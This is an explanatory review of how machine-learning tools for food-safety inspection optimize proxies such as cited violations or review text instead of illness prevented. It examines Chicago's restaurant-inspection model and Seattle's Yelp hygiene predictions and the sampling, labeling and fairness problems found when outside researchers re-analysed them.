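# Specification failures when AI optimizes food supply chains and safety inspection

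## What these systems measure and what they miss

Food businesses and regulators use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly machine learning, to rank restaurants for inspection, choose shipments for testing at the border, flag carcasses on slaughter lines, advise farmers on their crops and set the size of supermarket orders. *Artificial Intelligence for food safety* (van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi, 2025), a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, covers 133 research papers on AI in food safety. Of these, 115 dealt with scientific advice, mainly laboratory testing, and only seven with inspection and border control.

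Each of these systems needs a score to improve, and that score has to be something people can count. A specification failure happens when a system does what its stated objective rewards, but the objective omits or misstates what its owners wanted. This happens easily with food because the faults that are easy to record (a cracked tile, a bruised carcass, an unsold loaf) are often different from the ones that put people in hospital.

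A few of these failures have happened and been documented. The evidence for others comes from analysis or simulation, which can establish a weakness without showing that it made anyone ill. Some are supported only by argument so far.

### How food control works

In food safety, a hazard is a biological, chemical or physical agent in food that can cause harm. Biological hazards include viruses, parasites and bacteria such as Salmonella. Chemical hazards include lead, arsenic, pesticide residues and the toxins that moulds produce. Physical hazards include slivers of glass or metal.

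Which food hazards look most serious depends on whether one counts illnesses or deaths. Lake, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2026), in *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*, estimate that 42 food hazards caused 866 million illnesses (uncertainty interval 680 million to 1.09 billion) and 1.52 million deaths (0.78 to 2.51 million) in 2021. Biological hazards caused about 860 million of the illnesses, but chemical hazards caused 73% of the deaths, according to WHO's *Unsafe food causes 866 million illnesses and 1.5 million deaths annually* (2026). An agency that judged its performance by the number of illnesses would therefore give very little weight to chemical hazards such as arsenic.

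The World Health Organization's previous count, for 2010, was 420,000 deaths. Most of the difference between that and the new count comes from arsenic and lead, which the earlier edition did not cover; the overall burden of disease from food actually fell between 2000 and 2021. The new edition still omits pesticide residues, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and PFAS, which are long-lived industrial chemicals, because data are lacking.

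Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is the standard method food businesses use to identify and control hazards. Its reference text is *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022), published by Codex Alimentarius, the international body that sets food standards. A factory that makes cooked sliced ham, for example, first works out which hazards matter. One of them will be Listeria, a bacterium that raw meat can carry. Cooking can then serve as a critical control point, a production step where the factory can prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to a safe level. The factory sets a minimum temperature and holding time for that step, monitors every batch against them, decides in advance what to do with a batch that falls short, and keeps records throughout.

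The factory must also have evidence that this temperature and time kill Listeria. Validation means gathering such evidence, before anyone relies on a control, to show that it does what its makers claim under real conditions. An AI model needs the same validation. Verification comes afterwards and means checking that the control is still working as intended. Codex Alimentarius also calls for a review of the whole system whenever a change to an ingredient, process or piece of equipment could affect the hazards.

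Food businesses are responsible for the safety of their food, and official inspectors check on them by visiting premises, reading records and taking samples. In an older account of how the US Food and Drug Administration sampled seafood, the National Academies distinguished two kinds of sample, though the agency took neither from most lots. Surveillance samples show the general state of the product, while compliance samples test a lot that inspectors already suspect.

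Testing more of each batch catches more contamination, but catching it reliably can take hundreds of samples. If a fraction *p* of the units in a batch carry a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) and a laboratory tests *n* of them, the chance of at least one positive result is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Relevance of microbial finished product testing in food safety management* (Zwietering, Jacxsens and colleagues, 2016) applies this formula to a batch of 100,000 chocolate bars, of which 1,000 carry Salmonella. Testing 60 bars detects the contamination 45% of the time, and testing five detects it about 5% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 300 bars, none of which could be sold afterwards. The formula assumes that the bacteria are spread evenly through the batch, but in practice they tend to clump.

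Peterz, a co-author of that review, says in webinar slides that the sample tested is often 300 grams out of 30,000 kilograms, or 0.001%. A contaminated batch that passes is a false negative, meaning a hazardous item or site that the system accepts as safe. HACCP exists largely because end-of-line testing produces so many false negatives.

### Objectives and proxies

Regulators can carry out only a limited number of visits and tests, so it makes sense to target them. A typical targeting model learns from past inspections. Each inspection has a label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict, such as "critical violation: yes". The regulator then visits the sites with the highest predictions and judges the model by its hit rate, the share of inspections or tests that find a violation. Chicago's restaurant model, for example, is based on predicted violations.

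Violations cited are a proxy for illness prevented, meaning a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing that matters. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a system's goal at three levels. The ideal specification is what the designers want, which for an inspection model might be fewer people falling ill. The design specification is the objective they write down, nearly always a simplification, such as more violations per visit. The revealed specification is how the system behaves in use, which might be to fill the visiting list with restaurants that have worn floors.

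This problem also occurs outside AI. LawAI's *The governance misspecification problem* describes it in legal rules, which also rely on proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour stands in for "drive safely". It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it may still be the better rule because drivers can follow it and police can enforce it. A count of visible faults has the same two defects, since it includes a chipped tile that harms nobody and leaves out Salmonella in a spotless room. These defects are no reason to stop counting visible faults, but someone has to measure how closely the count tracks the hazard to know whether it is good enough.

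### Three faults that a high score can hide

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome that people care about and Y for the label in the data. It lists five ways the two can differ. For food, three faults account for most of the differences.

Developers can choose the wrong thing for a model to predict even when their data is accurate. In health care, they have built models to predict the cost of a patient's treatment when they wanted to know how much treatment the patient needed. An inspection model trained on accurate records of violations has the same problem if the goal is to prevent illness, and more records would only make it better at predicting violations.

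In other cases, the target is right but the data are biased. For example, a regulator that wants to find Salmonella may have test results mostly from plants that inspectors already distrusted or from regions with good laboratories. A model that fits those results well has partly learned where people tested for Salmonella.

The hazard may also be missing from the data because nobody tested for it. Even perfect labels would not help if the input lacks the necessary information, as when a photograph of a carcass shows no trace of the bacteria on it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart disease from heart tracings, considers both which cases get labeled and how much the input can reveal about the target.

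Plain inaccuracy, where a model predicts its own label badly, is a different problem. Developers can detect it by testing the model on cases held back from training, and can often fix it with more data or a better algorithm. That test does not reveal the three faults above, because the held-back cases come from the same records and have the same flaws. Drift, the loss of accuracy after deployment because products, conditions or practices have changed, is also a form of inaccuracy, but a one-time check will miss it because it appears later. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025), the FSA Science Council's report for Britain's Food Standards Agency, identifies drift and missed rare diseases as risks of using AI in slaughterhouses. The report drew on a workshop about hypothetical cases, so these are experts' concerns, not observed failures.

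The biased record often takes the form of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for inspected cases, so errors among the rest stay hidden. The standard illustration is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) works through. A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases that defendant. Medical researchers have long called this problem verification bias, where only some patients get the definitive test. In food safety, an uninspected plant has no label, which is easy to misread as "clean". The core difficulty, according to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve. Statistical corrections exist, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective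 labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard ones often fail here. The problem is worse if the people who chose the cases knew things that were never recorded, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. For example, if an inspector returned to a plant because of a smell but didn't record it, the model gets the inspection result without the reason for the visit.

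Long before AI, inspectors had results only for the sites they visited, a problem known as selective labels. A model adds a feedback loop when its choices decide what data inspectors collect and that data trains the next model. Suppose the first model ranks old buildings first. Inspectors visit those buildings, so the next year's training data contain plenty of faults in old buildings and almost nothing about new ones. The second model is then even more likely to rank old buildings first. If a new factory becomes contaminated with Salmonella, nobody visits and the error goes unrecorded. The hit rate, meaning the share of visits that find a fault, can stay high throughout. Choosing a few visits at random each year would weaken the loop but lower the hit rate.

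### A thousand plants

A hypothetical example shows how much an inspection program's hit rate can differ from the protection it provides. A regulator oversees 1,000 plants and can carry out 100 inspections. Of these plants, 100 have a visible fault and 20 have a pathogen. The two are independent, so a plant with a visible fault is as likely as any other to have the pathogen.

If the regulator picks plants at random, its inspectors will find about 10 visible faults and reach about 2 contaminated plants. If it instead uses a model that predicts visible faults perfectly, inspectors will go to exactly the 100 faulty plants, and the hit rate will rise from 10% to 100%. But 2% of those plants carry the pathogen, as 2% of all plants do, so inspectors will still reach about 2 contaminated plants and miss about 18. The risk of missing all 20 also stays the same, at roughly one in eight.

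"Reach" is also too strong a word. An inspector who only looks around will not find bacteria, and one who takes 60 samples from a batch like the chocolate above will find them less than half the time.

The result assumes that contamination and visible faults are independent, which may not hold in real plants. The model's performance depends on the share of contaminated plants that have a visible fault. If that share is 10%, the same as for plants in general, the model does as well as chance. The table adds a case in which contaminated plants look cleaner than average (5% have a visible fault) and one in which they look dirtier (30% do).

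| Contaminated plants look | Contaminated plants the model's visits reach | Contamination among the 100 visited | Contamination among the 900 unvisited | Hit rate for visible faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same as others | 2 of 20 | 2% | 2.0% | 100% |
| cleaner | 1 of 20 | 1% | 2.1% | 100% |
| dirtier | 6 of 20 | 6% | 1.6% | 100% |

If contaminated plants look cleaner, the perfect model does worse than choosing plants at random, and the low contamination rate in its own records will make the industry seem safer than it is. If they look dirtier, the model triples the number of contaminated plants that inspectors reach, though inspectors still miss 14 of the 20. The hit rate, in the last column, is identical in every row, so a regulator who watches only that figure cannot tell which case applies. The only way to find out is to test for the pathogen at some of the plants the model did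 not choose, and any audit would have to start there.

Published studies often report nothing beyond that last column. Van Meer and colleagues describe a border-control model whose flagged consignments broke the rules up to three times as often as randomly sampled ones. That is good news for whatever the border laboratory tests for, but any row of the table could apply to a contaminant it doesn't test for.

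It is reasonable to expect the dirtier row in practice, because careless management may lead to both broken tiles and bad hygiene, which would make the tiles a useful warning. But the plants can respond. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law means that a proxy that works could stop working, though it does not explain the independent case, where there was no pattern to begin with.

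*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a measure can fail when it is optimized into four groups. The adversarial variant, in which people with different goals react to the measure, fits inspection best. Once managers learn that visible faults bring inspectors, the cheapest response is to repair those faults. Codex Alimentarius advises plants to take more care over surfaces that touch ready-to-eat food than over walls and ceilings, but a manager worried about the model has a motive to do the reverse. Careless plants would then gradually come to be classed as cleaner, and the regulator's records would not show the error because its inspectors would have stopped visiting them.

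## Chicago: scheduling restaurant inspections by predicted violations

Chicago has more than 15,000 restaurants, groceries and other food businesses, and in the mid-2010s it had about three dozen inspectors to visit them. In 2015 the city began scheduling those visits with a machine learning model that predicts which businesses will have a critical violation. The city published the model's code and most of its data, which allowed two outside research groups to check the work. Both found that much of the model's behavior came from its use of the inspector as a predictor.

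### The model and its test

The city's data team built the model with the Department of Public Health and volunteers from the insurer Allstate. They trained it only on routine inspections, leaving out visits that followed a complaint, because complaints reflect the public's biases. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes one area where residents were more likely to report illness from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food.

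The model was trained to predict whether an inspector would cite at least one of 14 "critical" violations, which the food code of the time treated as immediate health hazards. About 14% of the training inspections had one. This is a fairly good proxy for illness, and much closer to the hazard than a minor violation such as a chipped tile, but it gives every critical violation the same weight. Kannan and colleagues counted what inspectors cited on routine visits between 2010 and mid-2018. Inspectors cited food at the wrong temperature in 9.3% of inspections and inadequate toilets in 1.9%, but failures to prevent cross-contamination, such as raw chicken dripping on salad, in only 0.5%. They cited the rule that keeps infected staff away from food only eight times in that period. A cook with norovirus can infect many customers, but an inspector can rarely tell on a single visit that a cook is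 ill, so the model had almost no examples of this violation to learn from.

The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of statistical model. It multiplies each predictor *x* by a fixed weight *b*, called a coefficient, and adds up the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₆*x*₁₆

Here *p* is the predicted chance of a critical violation and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. Adding an amount *b* to the score multiplies the odds by e*ᵇ*. Six of the 16 predictors identify a group of inspectors. The other ten are:

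- whether the last inspection found a critical violation, and whether it found a serious one (the next category down)
- the time since the last inspection, and whether the business is more than four years old
- whether it has an alcohol license or a tobacco license
- the day's high temperature
- the density of burglaries, sanitation complaints and requests for garbage carts nearby

The team trained the model on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014 and tested it on 1,637 from September and October 2014. Inspectors had made the test visits in their usual order. Afterwards the team sorted the same visits by predicted risk and worked out when inspectors would have found each violation in the new order.

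Of the 1,637 businesses, 258 had a critical violation. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors found 141 of them (55%) in the first half of the work, and would have found 178 (69%) in that half if they had followed the model's order. On average, they would have found a violation 7.4 days sooner. The standard deviation was 25 days, so the effect varied widely between businesses, and inspectors would have reached some of the violators later than they did.

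Megan Thompson of PBS reported in 2016, in *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media*, that the model had raised the rate of finding violations by 25%. That figure is the rise from 141 to 178 violations found in the first half of the test. The total was 258 either way. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Delivering Faster Results with Food Inspection Forecasting* makes clear that inspectors would find violations faster but would not find more of them. The city expected faster detection to prevent illness, which is plausible, but the test did not measure illness.

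### The inspector as the strongest predictor

The inspector terms had by far the largest coefficients in the model, but public accounts emphasized more surprising predictors, such as burglaries and tobacco licenses. Data-Smart City Solutions' list of the main predictors omits the inspector.

To protect inspectors' privacy, the city published six groups named after colors instead of individual names. The team formed the groups by clustering inspectors' coefficients in an earlier version of the model, according to its slides, *Food Inspections*. The groups were therefore bound to differ somewhat in the training data, but the gap is surprisingly large. The table gives Kannan and colleagues' figures for each group, except in the last column, which comes from a second re-analysis, *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021).

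| Inspector group | Training inspections | Hit rate | Coefficient | Hit rate at restaurants that another group also inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | +1.555 | 40.2% |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | +0.950 | 25.2% |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | +0.202 | 15.1% |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | −0.244 | 9.2% |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | −0.697 | 6.7% |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | −1.306 | 2.5% |

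The purple and blue groups made less than a quarter of the inspections but about half of those that found a critical violation.

Most of the difference between the groups comes from the inspectors, rather than from the purple group working in worse kitchens. When Singh and colleagues looked only at restaurants that inspectors from more than one group had visited, the gap barely changed. They also looked at pairs of visits to the same restaurant. A brown inspector finding nothing and a purple inspector then finding a critical violation was much more common than brown finding one and purple then finding nothing.

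That does not mean the brown group is negligent. As Singh and colleagues point out, an inspector who sees a problem can cite it or explain it to the owner and have it fixed on the spot. Two inspectors could see the same warm refrigerator and leave different records. The label therefore reflects both the kitchen's condition and the inspector's habits, and the published data can't show whether an inspector was lenient or missed a problem. Sending a different inspector back to a random sample of restaurants would help distinguish the two.

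A link to one of these groups can change a restaurant's predicted risk, and so its place in the ranking, more than a past critical violation does. For a restaurant with a 14% chance of a critical violation, a past critical violation (coefficient +0.427) multiplies the odds by about 1.5 and raises the chance to about 20%. A link to the purple group multiplies the odds by 4.7 and raises the chance to about 44%, while a link to the brown group lowers it to about 4%.

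In a hypothetical pair of otherwise similar restaurants, the first had a clean last inspection and has a link to the purple group, so these terms add 1.555 to its score. The second had a critical violation last time and has a link to the brown group, so its terms come to −1.306 + 0.427 = −0.879. The clean restaurant's predicted odds are about 11 times higher, so it is inspected first. If the second restaurant also had a serious violation last time (+0.302) and holds alcohol and tobacco licenses (+0.411 and +0.171), its total still rises only to about zero. At 0.097 per year since the last inspection, it would then have to go uninspected for 16 years longer than the clean restaurant to catch up.

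Singh and colleagues' table lists the weights for past critical and past serious violations the other way round, as 0.302 and 0.427, which would put the second restaurant slightly further behind in the first comparison. Tom Schenk, who led the city's data team, told Thompson that businesses with tobacco licenses had fewer violations because they had a valuable license to protect. But in both re-analyses the tobacco coefficient is positive, meaning that these licenses are associated with more violations.

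The papers also differ on which inspector the variable describes. Kannan and colleagues take it to be the one who made the previous visit, and Singh and colleagues the one who makes the visit being predicted. The City of Chicago lists "Inspector assigned" among the predictors, which suggests the second reading but doesn't settle it. On that reading, using the model is somewhat circular, because a restaurant's score depends on who will inspect it, yet Thompson describes the city's director of food protection using the scores to decide where inspectors went. On the first reading, a restaurant that passed its last inspection can still move up or down the list because of who carried it out. Kannan and colleagues object that restaurants have no say in who inspects them, an objection that applies to both readings.

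This is a specification failure because the city wanted to find dangerous restaurants sooner, but its objective rewarded finding *citations* sooner. Moving the strictest inspectors' restaurants to the front is an effective way to do that. In the test, the model put all 99 restaurants linked to the purple group among the first 234 visits, and 43 of the 99 had a critical violation. If the real schedule had reached 55% of those 43 in the first half, as it did for violators in general, the model's order would have brought forward 19 or 20 of them, about half of its total gain of 37.

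Some of that gain may not be achievable in practice. Singh and colleagues ask what the other inspectors would do while the purple group worked through its restaurants, and what the purple group would do afterwards. The city could give some of the visits to other inspectors, but the results would probably change, since a brown inspector might not cite violations that a purple one would.

### What the simulation assumes

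The 7.4-day figure also depends on an assumption that Kannan and colleagues call time invariance. If an inspector found a violation on October 20, the simulation assumes that the same violation was present on September 5, and that a restaurant with a clean visit would have been clean on any other day. This is doubtful for faults that come and go, such as a failing refrigerator or a sink without soap. Kannan and colleagues found that the two temperature-related violations, which are the two most common critical violations, were more frequent in summer. The pattern held when they compared 8,783 inspections within 51 restaurant chains, so seasonal differences in the kinds of restaurant visited don't fully explain it.

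The order of visits may also change what inspectors record. Singh and colleagues cite 2020 research by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, which found that citations can depend on the outcome of the inspector's previous inspection and on where a visit falls in the inspector's day. The same kitchen might get a different record at nine in the morning than at four in the afternoon. This is a problem for a scheduling model because changing the schedule changes the labels. For example, if a bad kitchen makes an inspector stricter at the next one, scheduling the predicted worst restaurants one after another would produce extra citations early and make the model look better than it is.

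Kannan and colleagues suggest a related effect. Chicago's inspectors did not see the risk scores, but they could guess that a restaurant near the top of the list was predicted to have violations and look harder for them. The prediction would then help cause the result that confirmed it. Neither Kannan and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues tested whether this happened.

### Hit rates after the launch

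Kannan and colleagues studied what happened once the city used the model, which a simulation can't show. They compared inspections before and after January 2015, the starting date they give, using 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 that followed complaints. They reasoned that if the model was catching problems earlier, inspectors should find at least as many violations as before on routine visits and no more than before on complaint visits, because they would already have dealt with some of the problems.

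Routine hit rates rose for several critical violations, including the two related to temperature, but complaint hit rates rose as well. Kannan and colleagues suggest that restaurants opening and closing might explain this, or that better training had made inspectors stricter. When they showed the results to the health department, staff said changes made after feedback from the state health department could be the reason.

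This comparison is limited evidence because if inspectors everywhere became stricter, both rates would rise whether or not the model worked. The launch date is also uncertain. The Chicago Mayor's Press Office's *Mayor Emanuel Announces New Innovative System to Prioritize Food Safety Health Inspections* (2015) announced the launch on July 30, so some of the "after" months may belong with the "before" ones. The records don't show that the model failed, but they don't confirm the 7.4-day figure in real use either.

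Even a clear rise in the hit rate would have been hard to interpret. Kannan and colleagues argue that it could mean inspectors are finding more of the violations that exist, or that restaurants are committing more of them. If inspections worked so well that every kitchen complied, the hit rate would fall to zero. The measure also makes programs that visit only a few likely offenders, such as Google's FINDER, look better than routine inspections, which have to cover every restaurant.

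Their preferred remedy was better information about the food itself. The model's predictors include nearby burglaries but nothing about what a kitchen cooks or how it stores food. They propose adding the main ingredients, whether food sits on display before serving, and the time since the last pest control visit. These would bring the model closer to a HACCP assessment, although it would still predict citations.

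### Which neighborhoods wait longer

Inspectors tend to work in particular parts of a city, so a model that ranks inspectors also ranks neighborhoods. In Singh and colleagues' data, the purple group of inspectors did 98% of its inspections in the center, the North Side and the Far North Side. The brown group did about 80% of its inspections in the West, Northwest, Southwest and Far Southwest.

Singh and colleagues repeated the city's simulation over 16 periods of 60 days and measured how long it took to find critical violations in each of nine regions. Under the real schedule, every region was close to the citywide average, but under the model's schedule, four regions did better than average and five did worse. In two of those five, violations were found at least 10 days later than the model's average. In the city's test, that average was about a week faster than the real schedule's. If the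 gain was similar in these 16 periods, residents of the two slowest regions would have waited around three days longer than without the model. Singh and colleagues found only small differences by race and income, but they were unsure whether the schedule was fair in those respects or their method was too crude to detect a problem.

These delays come from a simulation, and real schedulers may have reduced them. According to Kannan and colleagues, the director of food protection considered the scores along with other knowledge and practical constraints.

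Singh and colleagues tried deleting the inspector variables and retraining the model. This narrowed the gaps between inspector groups, but the purple group's restaurants still came first and the brown group's last, and the regions saw no clear improvement. They attribute this to correlations between the inspector groups and the remaining predictors. The "past critical violation" predictor is probably one source of the problem. A restaurant that purple inspectors visit has about a 40% chance of having a past critical violation on file, compared with about 2.5% for one that brown inspectors visit, so this predictor carries much of the same information as the deleted variables. The retrained model also used the same labels, written by the same inspectors.

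They also tried setting the inspector terms to zero in the city's existing model when scoring restaurants, with similar results. Retraining the model with a limit on how closely its predictions could follow the inspector groups worked better. This brought the brown group's restaurants back to the average and helped the slowest regions considerably, but left substantial differences across the city.

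The most even results came from changing the scheduling so that each inspector group keeps its original number of visits on each day, and the model only decides which of the group's own restaurants to visit. A high citation rate in one group therefore cannot push back another group's restaurants. Every restaurant on the purple list has the same +1.555 in its score, so that term cannot affect the order within the list. The differences between the purple and brown groups and between the North and Northwest sides became negligible. The method also keeps each group's daily workload realistic.

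Sorting within groups finds violations more slowly on average than the city's original ordering, which was still the fastest. Some of that advantage was probably never real, though, given how much of the original ordering's speed came from the purple group. Sorting within groups also assumes that each inspector applies the same standard from month to month. It makes the ranking fairer but no better at finding problems the label leaves out, such as the cook with norovirus.

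### Does only the order change?

The city defends the model by saying that inspectors still visit every restaurant and that the model only affects when. Kannan and colleagues accept this and say that it lowers the risk of a feedback loop, because every restaurant gets a new label whatever its score. If the city's claim were true, the harm from a bad ranking would be limited to some weeks of delay.

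Chicago was not inspecting every restaurant as often as required. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Chicago Department of Public Health Food Establishment Inspections* (2016) found that the department could not say when, if ever, it had last met the required frequency. It also found that in 2015, the year the model launched, only 3,566 high-risk establishments, or 43.9%, had both of their required inspections. Only 24.8% of low-risk establishments had even one inspection over two years. The auditors estimated that the department needed at least 56 more inspectors, which would have more than doubled its staff.

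When there are too few inspectors to finish the list, restaurants near the bottom may not be visited at all. The Mayor's Press Office announced that the department was using the model to order visits among the highest-risk establishments, and more than half of those establishments missed at least one required inspection that year. The published figures don't show whether the missed inspections were at restaurants the model scored low, so this harm is possible but undocumented. If they were, a retrained model would have been open to a feedback loop. In 2017 the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the department had begun to fix the problem of missed inspections, but that a full solution depended on the state.

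Inspecting every restaurant would also limit the benefit of the model. Suppose inspectors visit a restaurant every six months. Making one visit a week earlier shortens the gap before it, but if the restaurant keeps its new place in the next round, the next gap is six months again. For the benefit to recur, the ranking has to respond to changes in the kitchen, but the largest term in this model changes only when the restaurant gets a different inspector.

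### Do inspection results predict outbreaks?

All of this matters much less if critical violations predict illness poorly. Researchers had studied this relationship in three parts of the United States well before Chicago built its model, and they reached different conclusions.

The most encouraging result came from Seattle and the surrounding King County in 1989, where restaurants with low inspection scores were more likely to have outbreaks. *Predictive Models for Food Code Violations* (2020), a review by a retired health inspector, reports that the researchers compared 28 outbreaks with matched controls. In Miami-Dade County, Florida, a 2001 study found no correlation between inspection results and outbreaks. According to Singh and colleagues, a 2004 Tennessee study found that establishments with outbreaks did not consistently match the criteria for high risk. The Tennessee study used 167,574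 inspections and also found wide variation among the 190 inspectors who had each made at least 100.

That variation may help explain the conflict. If one inspector would cite a kitchen 40% of the time and another 2.5% of the time, the record reflects the inspector as much as the kitchen, and that noise could easily hide a real link between dirty kitchens and outbreaks. Outbreaks are also rare, and investigators miss many of them. The Miami-Dade result therefore suggests that inspection records can be too noisy to reveal the link, but it doesn't prove that kitchen conditions are irrelevant to illness. The Seattle researchers found that inspectors there were consistent about temperature violations, though less so in their overall scores, and that consistency might be one reason the link showed up. Chicago's inspectors were inconsistent even about temperature, with the purple group having the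 highest hit rates for both temperature-related violations.

None of the three studies tested Chicago's label, and neither re-analysis of the model used data on illness, so it is unknown how well the citations it predicts track foodborne illness. Comparing each restaurant's citations with later reports of illness, while accounting for differences between inspectors, could begin to answer that question. The 2020 review outlines a way to schedule inspections using individual cases of foodborne illness, without waiting for an outbreak.

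### Whether the model is still in use

The clearest evidence that Chicago used the model in practice is Thompson's February 2016 report. Gerrin Cheek Butler, the director of food protection, described sending inspectors to the highest-scoring restaurants first and said they were finding more critical and serious violations in the first quarter of the year. Montgomery County, Maryland, had also tried the code by then and, in a test, found violations three days earlier than before.

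In July 2018 Chicago adopted a new food code that organized violations differently, so inspectors stopped producing the label that the model had learned to predict, an example of abrupt drift. Kannan and colleagues advised the city to match old violations to new ones and retrain the model, since a single year of new records might not be enough. In 2019 they still described the model as the existing policy, but were unsure whether it would carry over to the new code. The minutes of the Chicago Board of Health (2019) record Butler's April presentation on food inspection but do not mention the model. It is unclear whether Chicago retrained the model, replaced it or stopped using it.

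## Seattle, Boston and Britain: predicting hygiene from reviews, searches and neighbourhood data

Chicago's model drew mainly on the health department's own records, which gain only one or two entries a year for a typical restaurant. Customers produce far more data when they write reviews, search for their symptoms and carry phones that log where they ate. Researchers in the United States tried to identify risky kitchens from this data, and Britain's Food Standards Agency tried using census data to predict hygiene at businesses that no inspector had visited yet. Nobody collected any of this data to measure hygiene, so its value depends on how much it adds to what inspectors already know.

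### Seattle's reviews

In *Where Not to Eat?*, Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2013) matched 152,000 Yelp reviews to about 13,000 hygiene inspections at 1,756 Seattle restaurants. For each inspection, they combined all the reviews written since the previous inspection into a single document. They then trained a model to tell from the words and word pairs whether the restaurant was "hygienic" or "unhygienic". They counted a restaurant as "unhygienic" if inspectors had given it more than 50 penalty points and "hygienic" if it had none.

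Predictions based on the words alone were right 82.7% of the time. Those based on a restaurant's past inspections were right 72.2% of the time, and those based on its average star rating only 57.5%, a little better than a coin toss. The words that counted against a restaurant included obvious ones such as "gross", "sticky" and "dirty", but also "noodle", "cheap", "Vietnamese" and "Thai". Words that counted in its favor included "date", "husband" and "Belgian".

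Kang and colleagues concluded that cities could use reviews to target inspections. Newspapers took up the idea, and Yelp's chief executive said reviews could beat "gold standard" health measures.

### How the sample inflated the accuracy

Altenburger and Ho (2019) report in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* that they spent three months trying to reproduce the result from the published data and couldn't. Kang and colleagues then shared their code, which showed that the test had used only 612 of the 13,000 inspections. Half were the 306 inspections with more than 50 points, 2.3% of the total, and the other half came from the 4,571 with no points. The test left out every inspection in between, 63% of the total. Altenburger and Ho compare this to telling straight-A students from dropouts and ignoring the rest of the class.

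The 2013 paper had disclosed part of this. A footnote defines "hygienic" as having no violations, and a chart shows accuracy falling from 81% to 61% as the cutoff for "unhygienic" drops from 50 points to zero. The more serious mistake was visible only in the code. It took the clean inspections in order from a list sorted by restaurant, so repeat inspections of the same restaurants made up 72% of the clean group, compared with 12% in a random draw.

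The researchers trained the model on nine-tenths of the sample, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth. A restaurant with several clean inspections would often appear in both the training and test data. Its reviews contain words that identify it, such as "Chipotle", so the model could predict its results correctly by recognizing the restaurant, without learning anything about hygiene.

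Altenburger and Ho reran the test with the clean inspections drawn at random, and then again on all the inspections.

| Test | Accuracy from review words | Accuracy from past inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Original 612 inspections | 83% | 72% |
| 612 inspections, clean ones drawn at random | 69% | 71% |
| All 13,000 or so inspections | 62% | 67% |

The last row uses a different measure, because with so few unhygienic restaurants a model could call every one of them clean and be right 97.7% of the time. Class-averaged accuracy prevents that:

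½ × (share of unhygienic cases identified + share of other cases identified)

Half the sample is unhygienic, so a model that calls everything clean scores 50%, and 62% is a modest improvement on that. Accuracy on such a sample is a poor guide to how the model would perform in a city where hardly any restaurants are unhygienic. If the model were right 62% of the time in both groups, then out of 13,000 inspections it would flag about 190 of the 306 bad ones and about 4,800 of the others. Fewer than 4% of the flagged inspections would be bad, compared with 2.3% of inspections chosen at random. Even at the original 83% accuracy, the figure would be only about 10%.

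### What reviews add to an inspection record

The 50-point cutoff also had no meaning in Seattle. The county orders a return visit when a restaurant gets more than 35 points for critical violations, and closes it at more than 90. Altenburger and Ho therefore dropped the cutoff and predicted the full score for 12,613 routine inspections. They measured the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores.

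Always guessing the average score gave an error of 222. Review text alone lowered it to 210, and inspection history alone lowered it to 192. A model with inspection history, cuisine and ZIP code reached 183.6. When Altenburger and Ho added all the Yelp data to that model, the error rose slightly to 185.7. Reviews helped a little when the model had only inspection history, but a health department also knows where a restaurant is and what it serves.

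None of these models is very accurate. The typical error, found by taking square roots, falls from about 15 points with blind guessing to about 13.5 with the best model.

Altenburger and Ho acknowledge that a better method of analysing the reviews might predict hygiene more accurately. Current language models analyse text far better than the tools of 2019, and neither study tried one. But these models could extract only what diners noticed, which wouldn't include conditions inside the refrigerator.

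Reviews may still contain information about illness. Both studies judged them by how well they predicted inspection scores, which depend heavily on the inspector. In a magazine article later that year, Altenburger and Ho (2019) mention one inspector in the county, widely known as the toughest, who cited violations at many times the rate of others. A review saying that a whole table fell ill could be accurate and valuable even if the next inspector gave the kitchen no violation points, but neither study would have counted it as a success.

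### Whom customers blame

Ho and Altenburger also tested whether customers complain equally about restaurants with the same inspection score, and summarized the results in Food Safety News (2019). They matched more than 77,000 New York City inspections with food-poisoning complaints to the city's 311 line, and the Seattle inspections with suspicious terms in Yelp reviews. Asian restaurants drew more complaints than other restaurants with the same score.

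Ho and Altenburger think it unlikely that customers had noticed a danger the inspectors missed, because most of the risk is in the kitchen, where customers don't go. They cite a study in which complaints were, if anything, rarer where critical violations were more common. People are also bad at working out what made them ill. They usually blame their last meal, though symptoms often take days to appear. Prejudice can easily influence such an uncertain guess, and one Yelp reviewer wrote, "I expect all restaurants in Chinatown to be dirty."

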